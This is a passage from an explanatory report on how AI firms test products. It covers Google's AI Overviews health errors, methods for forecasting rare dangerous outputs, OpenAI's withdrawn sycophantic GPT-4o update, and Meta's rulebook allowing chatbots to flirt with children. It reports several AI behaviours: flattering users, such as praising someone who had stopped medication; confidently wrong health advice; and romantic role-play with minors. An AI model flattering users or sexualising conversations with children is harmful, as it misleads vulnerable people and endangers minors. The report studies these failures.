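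In an offline evaluation somebody checks every answer, but on live traffic the firm may hear only about failures that users notice and report. If each failure has a probability *d* of reaching the firm, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* queries without a complaint is about 3/(*nd*). If *d* is one in a thousand, 10 million queries without a complaint give the same limit as 10,000 laboratory tests without a failure. Low reporting and the rarity of odd queries could both explain why Google's tests on live traffic did not prevent the failures of May 2024.

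### Forecasting failures from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. The researchers, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, estimate that chance for every query in the test set, which is much more informative than a pass or a fail. They then estimate how much riskier the riskiest query is likely to be as the number of queries grows.

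In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, with ten times as many queries. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, giving chances of roughly 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. The firm gets this warning before it has seen any dangerous answers. The researchers' actual method is to convert each query's probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are.

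The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That margin is wide, but a conventional test that found no failures would have given almost no basis for a forecast. Across all forecasts for the single riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

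The method still depends on the choice of test queries. Jones and colleagues note that data from a trial with real users can make the test set more realistic but can't account for changes in use over time. A follow-up paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that the forecasts usually overestimate failures. They can underestimate them if the test set misses a rare kind of query that often fails, such as the question about rocks.

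A second approach deliberately makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. Those 50 answers then count as 0.05 of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 500 tests of the original without a failure could only have put the rate below 1 in 167. The technique needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force.

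*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model partway through writing its answers and allocates more of the remaining samples to the partial answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. The method does not use a second model.

All of these methods need someone to supply the queries and a reliable way to recognise a failure. They suit dangers a firm already knows about, such as recipes for poison gas. They would have been less useful against the satire, where the hard part was thinking of the query.

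### Health answers in 2026

Errors about illness are harder to spot than advice to eat rocks. For an investigation published in January 2026, the Guardian showed health-related overviews to charities and medical experts. One overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that it could leave patients too unwell for treatment, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Other experts criticised summaries about psychosis, eating disorders and tests for vaginal cancer.

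Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice, and that the "vast majority" of overviews were factual and helpful. It again compared their accuracy to that of featured snippets.

Some overviews had also given normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity, so people with liver disease might have thought they were well and put off seeing a doctor. After the Guardian's report, the exact searches it had quoted stopped producing overviews, but slightly reworded ones sometimes still did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information*. Google would not comment on individual removals. In 2024 Reid had written that Google does not simply fix queries one by one. Google may also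 have been working on a broader repair, but the changes outsiders could see resembled the old block on "gorilla".

Examples like these can't show how often AI Overviews are wrong. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Miami Herald, describes an attempt to measure this. At the Times's request, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

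The article converted the 9% error rate into tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, which is probably much too high. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in spring 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. At that rate there would be 7 million wrong answers an hour, and even that assumes ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

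A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi, which sells tools for building the kind of AI checker it used, responded that Gemini models' scores on Google's own corrected version of the test are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. That answers the complaint about mistakes, but the complaint about what people search for is fair, and Google could settle it by publishing error rates for real searches.

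Xu and colleagues used real searches to measure whether the pages an overview cites support its claims. They split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11% lacked support. The cited pages didn't mention most of these, and a cited page directly contradicted 2.7% of all claims. Health did best of the 19 topics, with about 95% of claims supported. This is encouraging, but only 839 of the 61,212 citations were on health, and a claim can match its source and still be false, as with the advice to eat rocks.

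*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on health. In September 2026, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with physician-written marking criteria for each question. Google produced overviews for 96.4% of them. An AI model marked the overviews, and in a check on 3,000 examples it agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another.

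The results were mixed:

- On questions about emergencies, 94.9% of overviews sent the user to care with appropriate urgency.
- Of the overviews marked for general factual accuracy, 93.4% contained no incorrect information.
- For 2,065 questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful statement that an answer should avoid. About 22% of the overviews made such a statement anyway. One example of such a statement was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.
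- The overviews earned only 22% of the points for completeness. Missing content also accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost.

The 22% covers only questions for which a physician had foreseen a particular error, and those may be harder than most, so it does not show that one in five health answers on Google is dangerous. The questions averaged 44 words, much longer than a typical search, and the physicians had written their criteria with longer chatbot answers in mind. However, the main findings held for the shorter questions alone. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, it found basic medical safeguards missing from the vast majority of overviews.

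Links did not make the health answers more reliable. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that carried a citation, and overviews without sources scored about as well as those with them. Overviews most often lacked sources on high-risk questions, where 17.6% cited none. Xu and colleagues found that cited pages supported a much larger share of statements, probably because they used simpler searches and a different checker.

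Reid's one in 7 million and this 22% could both be correct because they measure different things. Reid's figure was the share of all queries on which Google found a breach of its own rules in 2024. The 22% is the share of selected medical questions on which an overview made an error that a physician had warned against. A user with a worrying blood test is in a situation much closer to those medical questions than to the average query.

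### Learning from public use

Reid had a point when she wrote that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". No test set contains the questions people will invent next year, and only real use provides enough queries to reveal a fault that occurs once in several million. A firm that waited to rule out every such fault would never launch a search product. Google used what it learned to change how the feature handled whole types of query within about two weeks.

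However, public use is good at finding only the failures that people can recognise. In the formula 3/(*nd*), *d* is fairly high for the advice to eat rocks, because almost everyone who sees it knows it is wrong and many will share it. For a misleading range on a liver test, *d* is close to zero, because users searched for an answer they did not know and, if they later become ill, may never connect the illness with the search. Menczer (2026) adds in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI advice causes harm, no record of it exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. The rocks answer became famous within days of the launch, while the liver ranges made the news about 20 months after the launch, when journalists brought in experts.

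Google could close much of this gap by asking clinicians to check a random sample of the health overviews that real users see. Clinicians would catch errors that users can't, and if they found no dangerous overviews in a sample of 3,000, Google could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. Google may already do this privately, but its public replies have relied on general statements about accuracy.

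Outside pressure for such evidence grew during 2026. In June a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, Engadget reported (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Google challenged the ruling, according to MediaPost (*Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). In November Liver UK joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and other British health charities in an open letter asking the UK's minister for AI for safety standards for AI-generated health information and proper monitoring of its effects on patients (Liver UK, 2026).

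## ChatGPT's flattering update: warnings outweighed by user ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model's responses flattering and too agreeable. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give users the answers they want to hear, even when those answers are inaccurate or bad for them. A firm that relies on user ratings can easily miss sycophancy because many users like it.

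According to OpenAI's May 2 post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the firm began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the firm's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

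When a user asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists worse replies, including praise for a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. These examples come from users, but OpenAI admitted that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

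### The checks before launch

The post-mortem describes OpenAI's checks in unusual detail:

| Check | What it measured | Could it block a launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI does not call them blocking |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful to experienced model designers | No fixed rule |
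| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes |
| Tests for invented facts and deception | How often the model misled users | Mainly used to track progress |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and usage | OpenAI does not call it blocking |

OpenAI also runs red teaming and tests for catastrophic risks such as bioweapons, but only for its most advanced models and risky new products. A personality update to an existing model would not obviously qualify.

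The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm caused by users with bad intentions, and no launch test measured sycophancy. A sycophantic model harms users who have done nothing wrong, much as Microsoft's Copilot Designer produced sexualised pictures for people who had typed "car accident".

### How ratings can reward flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the training system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

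The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to spend her savings on a café that sells only cold soup. A frank answer, which tells her the plan will probably lose money, scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on ratings, the total reward is

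(1 − *w*) × main score + *w* × user rating

If user ratings carry no weight, the frank answer scores 0.80 and the flattering answer scores 0.60. If ratings carry a weight of 0.4, the frank answer scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, and the flattering answer scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. Training then pushes the model toward flattery, although the main signal still rewards the same things. The flattering answer scores higher whenever the weight on ratings exceeds one third.

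Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the firm sets *w* at 0.3, just under the limit, and also gives the model a memory. The flattering answer can now include the user's earlier successes, which raises its rating from 0.9 to 1.0.

| Changes | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
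| Ratings and memory | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The role of memory is uncertain. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The firm evaluated the combined model before launch, so it could have caught such an interaction, but only if one of its tests measured sycophancy.

### What the testers noticed

OpenAI had anticipated the harm. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against sycophancy. According to the post-mortem, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". They also had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance, but neither the discussions nor the research had led to any launch tests. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

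Another warning came from users. In March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At that time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress.

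The two accounts of the April testing differ. According to the post-mortem, some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

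Both accounts could be accurate if the testers discussed sycophancy on Slack but left the word out of their formal reports. But if the employees are right, the warning was much less vague than OpenAI suggested, and the managers would only have had to ask the team for examples.

The accounts also differ on the order of events. The post-mortem lists expert testing before the A/B test, while the Times places the team's check after it. In the Times version, engineers made many candidates and tried a handful on users. Users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. By this account, the Model Behavior team was objecting to a version that had already won the test with users.

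OpenAI chose to launch because users in the trial responded positively, and later said this "was the wrong call". It did not say who made the decision, which was one of Georgetown Law's open questions. In a commentary that shares the post-mortem's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override the vibe checks.

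The evaluations and the A/B test had not measured what worried the testers, so the good results were hardly evidence against the warning. Still, many firms would have launched a model that had good evaluations and that users liked, despite a few colleagues' bad feeling about it.

### Why the A/B test could not settle the question

The A/B test measured user approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win, so a sycophantic model would be expected to do well. The firm then picked the candidate that users liked best, which favoured flattery a second time.

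A bigger trial would have measured users' preference for the new version more precisely, but would not have shown whether they preferred it because it flattered them. If users prefer the new version in 55% of paired comparisons, the margin of error is about three percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about 0.3 points with 100,000.

Experimental evidence now supports this worry. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, with experiments on 2,405 people. After one conversation with a flattering AI about a conflict, people felt surer that they were right and were less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% without the flattery. Yet people trusted the flattering AI more and were keener to use it again, so it would have scored better in an A/B test based on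 ratings and return visits.

OpenAI could not have read that study in April 2025, but it had other reasons for caution. According to Georgetown Law, Anthropic had shown in 2023 that models trained to predict human preferences often favour a well-written sycophantic answer over an accurate one. In research begun in autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, but it does make daily return visits a poor sign that a product is good for people.

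Averages can also hide serious harm to a few users. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial with 100,000 users, that would be 70 people. If a new version raised the number by a fifth, to 84, the firm could easily mistake the increase for chance, even if it was looking for one. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 70,000 more people.

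An A/B test can measure sycophancy itself, however, if the firm grades a random sample of each version's answers for flattery. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 four months later.

### Should a vague warning block a launch?

The case against giving testers' warnings more weight is that testers often have misgivings about sound updates. Suppose 5 in every 100 updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers say that something feels off in 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would flag 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones, so only 4 of the 23 warnings, or 17%, would be right.

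If the firm cancelled every update that drew a warning, it would lose 19 good updates to stop 4 bad ones. Some of the 19 might have made the model more accurate or safer. Engineers would also resent a veto based on taste, especially if nobody could tell them what to fix, and managers would probably start to overrule it.

A short pause is much less disruptive than a cancellation. On these numbers, if a pause always reveals the fault, pausing is worthwhile whenever a bad launch does more than about six times as much damage as a delay (23 divided by 4). OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so if testers flagged 23% of them, the firm would pause about once a year.

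During the pause, someone must turn the feeling into a test that can produce an answer. The Model Spec requires the factual content of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, which suggests one such test. Testers could collect 200 bad business plans, present each as the user's own idea, and count how many the old and new versions endorse. They could then present the same plans as a stranger's and check whether the verdicts change.

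Some of the biases in Twitter's cropping software were too small to detect in 200 trials, but OpenAI called this update "noticeably more sycophantic", and users saw the change within a weekend. If the old version endorsed 40 of the 200 plans and the new one endorsed 100, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. A team could run such a test in a day or two.

Testers would need to choose topics with some care. Anthropic found sycophancy in only 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to May 2026 figures quoted by Willison. A test that used only business plans could miss the topics where sycophancy is most common.

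### What changed after the rollback

The rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Altman had said publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, included GG. GG remained the default while OpenAI worked on better tests.

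OpenAI's most concrete promise was to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, shows that it did. On a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

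This is a large improvement, measured partly on real conversations. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the report doesn't say whether the same grader produced the test scores. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid the kinds of flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler ones.

Outside evidence is thinner. Stanford psychiatrists working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. *TechRadar*'s "ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless" reported that some users found ChatGPT as flattering as ever, while the journalist's own five tests suggested otherwise. Five tests are too few to settle the question, because even if all five showed no flattery, the model could still flatter in up to 45% of similar cases.

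OpenAI's later reports for the default models give no sycophancy scores. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) contains none, and neither *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, lists a section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test privately. Instead, it publishes tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It introduced the mental health and emotional reliance tests in October 2025, alongside an update for which it consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The published tests cover some of the gravest dangers, but a model could pass all of them and still be sycophantic, for example by praising every business plan.

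### Launches despite worse scores

OpenAI also promised that behaviour problems could block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. The same reports show that a behaviour score fell in several launches. Each score is the share of acceptable answers in deliberately difficult conversations, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| New model | Test | Previous model | New model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
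| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance | 0.995 | 0.963 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

OpenAI described the two declines for GPT-5.1 as slight, but the share of unacceptable answers on emotional reliance nearly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. Early measurements on real users also suggested a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI judged that the decline for GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

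The August 2026 case most resembles the April 2025 one. The self-harm score fell by a statistically significant amount, and the share of unacceptable answers rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI launched the model after online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

This time OpenAI used the online experiments to look for harmful answers instead of counting user ratings, which is an improvement. The experiments are still weak evidence about rare harms, and OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 report that such measurements have "wide error bars". In the firm's defence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored better on self-harm than the versions of GPT-5.5 Instant that ChatGPT had used until June. Only the most recent version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

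None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise. It had never published the score at which it would block a launch, and the public might not hear about a release that its tests did stop. Willison has also complained that the firm explains very little about what these benchmarks test. Without a published threshold, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the model's behaviour can really block a launch or whether OpenAI routinely considers the scores and launches anyway.

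OpenAI has stricter rules for one other kind of behaviour. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even the company's own staff from using the model, which can find and exploit security flaws without step-by-step guidance.

The record on the other promises is mixed:

- **Announcing small changes.** OpenAI has largely done this. When it made GPT-5 warmer, it announced the "subtle" change and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a user's forum post, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. The announcement gave no figures. The system cards do disclose falling scores.
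- **Letting users choose a personality.** By late 2025 the options included "candid", "quirky" and "friendly".
- **Trying updates on volunteers first.** OpenAI promised an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases. The GPT-5.1 report mentions A/B tests but no such phase.
- **Giving more weight to expert testers.** The GPT-5.1 report gives test scores and online measurements, but not what hands-on testers thought.
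- **Favouring long-term satisfaction over quick feedback.** OpenAI has not shown how it changed the weights, and the commercial pressure grew. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That December, a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Low (2025) described a memo in which Altman asked for "better use of user signals".

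Altman's phrase could cover careful measures of long-term benefit as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Still, both memos show how hard it is for a safety team to defend a less flattering model, because its benefits are difficult to see while a drop in daily use is visible the next day.

### GPT-4o's retirement and the lawsuits

OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but some users found the new model cold and said they had lost a friend. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers because, it later said, some of them needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to a newer model (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Silberling (2026) wrote in TechCrunch that day that it was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy.

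For about six months, OpenAI sold access to a model it had measured as almost three times as sycophantic as the default. The Decoder reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but that this could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Altman acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want. Adults may reasonably choose a warm chatbot, but those most attached to a flattering one may also be the least able to notice how it affects them.

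By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he died in April 2025. The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists eight suits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry reports no court ruling on these allegations, which concern GPT-4o more broadly, not just the update that OpenAI withdrew after a few days.

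The lawsuits were at most part of the reason OpenAI retired the model, since it had already tried to do so in August 2025. The OECD entry suggests that the lawsuits led to the retirement, but its summary is AI-generated.

After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and Altman wrote that a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states could have serious problems. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. With hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis whatever chatbot they used, so the count alone can't show how many crises the flattery caused or worsened.

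## Meta's chatbot rules: harmful conduct approved in review

In August 2025 Reuters revealed that an internal rulebook at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, allowed the firm's chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. The fault lay in the rulebook itself, which several departments had approved. By contrast, OpenAI had a written rule against flattery but no launch test to enforce it, and xAI released changes to its chatbot Grok without effective review.

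### What the rulebook allowed

The rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report. It covered the firm's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on its social networks. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training these products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

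The passages about children caused most of the outcry. They allowed a chatbot to flirt with a child, take part in romantic role-play and admire a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One example listed as acceptable involved an eight-year-old. Other passages let the chatbots write a racist argument about intelligence, as an exception to a ban on hate speech. The chatbots could also write a false story about a real person's health if they added that it was untrue.

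Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were errors that contradicted the firm's policies, which banned content that sexualises children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, but Stone said it had not revised others that Reuters had raised. He admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The firm declined to share the new version of the document.

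In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Senator Hawley (2025) gave Meta until September 19 to produce every draft and marked-up version of the standards, along with lists of the products they governed and their known gaps. The drafts could show whether anyone had objected to the passages and who had overruled any objections. Senator Markey urged Meta, for the second time, to keep minors off its chatbots.

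The rulebook stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", which is a partial defence. Such a document sets a minimum, and a firm that sets it too high gets a chatbot that refuses harmless requests, as Google did with Gemini. The rulebook also can't show how often Meta's chatbots flirted with children. But contractors who apply a minimum will let through everything above it, so the minimum still has to exclude conduct that the firm would never defend in public.

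### Following the rules and having the right rules

In most of the earlier cases, the firm failed to measure the harm or measured it badly. But a chatbot that follows a bad rule can pass even a well-run test. Suppose a firm collects 1,000 conversations with users who say they are 14, and the chatbot flirts in 40 of them. Contractors check each conversation against the rulebook. If the rulebook bans flirting, they record 40 violations, or 4%, and the product fails any threshold below that. If the rulebook allows flirting, they record no violations and the product passes, even though the chatbot and the contractors have behaved in the same way.

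More careful checking would not help and could make things worse. Many firms score contractors on how closely their marks match the rulebook. At such a firm, a contractor who marks all 40 conversations as harmful would have 40 errors on her record, and her supervisor might tell her to follow the guidelines. If the firm trains its model on contractors' marks, correcting her also removes the examples that would have taught the chatbot not to flirt.

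Engineers call these two kinds of check verification and validation. Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether the specification is right for the people who will use the product. Offline evaluations and launch-blocking tests are mostly verification. Validation requires comparing the specification with something outside it, such as the law, a child psychologist's judgement or the reaction of a group of parents.

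According to Meta, its policies already banned what the rulebook allowed. Anyone who compared the two should have seen the conflict. Either nobody noticed it, or somebody did and approved the rulebook anyway.

How much protection approval by several departments gives depends on how they divide the work. Suppose three departments each have a 50% chance of rejecting a bad passage. If they judge it independently, it survives only one time in eight. But the lawyers may read for legal liability and the engineers for whether contractors can apply the rules consistently, and both may assume that the ethicist has judged whether the rules are right. The passage then survives half the time, as it would if the ethicist reviewed it alone. Reuters did not report how Meta's approvers divided the work, but with more than 200 pages to read, they had good reason to rely on one another.

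Publishing the rules would let outsiders do some of this checking. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec. Willison, in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, called documents like Meta's some of the best available descriptions of how these systems should behave, though he found it understandable that Meta kept this one confidential. A detailed rulebook can help people evade it, but a firm could publish its rules about children and withhold the details of how it detects violations.

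### What safety staff had warned

Meta's claim that the passages were a mistake became harder to assess in January 2026, when a New Mexico court made public some internal emails and messages. The state's attorney general had obtained them for a lawsuit about child safety on Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them.

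In January 2024, shortly before or around the release of the chatbots, Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults have romantic chats with characters who were supposed to be under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it. Other messages from February and March report what Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had decided:

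| Issue | Zuckerberg's position, according to colleagues | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Adults creating underage romantic characters | Block them | In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal found sexualised underage characters on Meta's services |
| Romantic or sexual chats with minors | Block "explicit" chats for at least the younger teenagers, but be "less restrictive than proposed" | The rulebook allowed romantic chats with children until August 2025 |
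| Letting parents turn the chatbots off | Rejected | Meta announced a control of this kind for its AI characters in October 2025 |

These are colleagues' accounts. The documents cited in the filing include nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself, and the state chose which ones to file. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and pointed out that even these documents show Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chats for younger users and on underage characters. That is a fair reading of the February message that describes both limits. According to the summary of a meeting that month, Zuckerberg also wanted to stress choice and "non-censorship" and to let adults have racier conversations, which is a reasonable position for adults.

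The record looks worse for teenagers. Meta employees wrote in March 2024 that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s could use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, wrote in an undated email that Meta's approach was unwise. He worried that sexual conversations might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and he predicted a public backlash.

The messages that Reuters quotes don't mention the rulebook, so they don't show who wrote its passages on children or why. But the rulebook permitted romance and prohibited more sexual language, which is close to the position that colleagues attributed to Zuckerberg, so the permission to flirt with teenagers is more likely to have been deliberate. The example about an eight-year-old may well have been a mistake, since nobody in the quoted messages argued for anything like it and Meta doesn't allow children under 13 on its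 platforms. Even if it was, Meta didn't remove it when the Wall Street Journal reported sexual role-play by the chatbots in April 2025. Meta removed the passages about four months later, when another news organisation asked about them.

People at Meta had imagined the harm and raised it early. Their warnings apparently reached the chief executive, who accepted some of their proposals and rejected others. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the safety staff mostly lacked power. More testing would have helped with one part of the problem, the underage characters, because the reported decision about them was sound but the product did not match it.

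### Changes to teenagers' access

In October 2025, Instagram and Meta's AI division announced new parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the topics their children discussed. Teenagers could already use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as sports and education. Meta also used software to find teenagers who claimed to be adults.

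On January 23, 2026, Meta went further and announced that it would stop all teenagers from using the characters until it had built a new version. Meta gave the new version as its reason, but the announcement came three days before the court documents became public and ten days before the New Mexico trial began. A pause protects more teenagers than a parental control because it also covers those whose parents never open the settings. But teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, which the rulebook had also covered.

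Meta said the assistant had age-appropriate protections inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. An outside standard is a useful check on a firm's judgement if someone outside the firm applies it. In April 2026 Meta added a note that the MPA, the film industry body behind the US ratings, had not worked on or endorsed Meta's content settings.

### Automating the risk review

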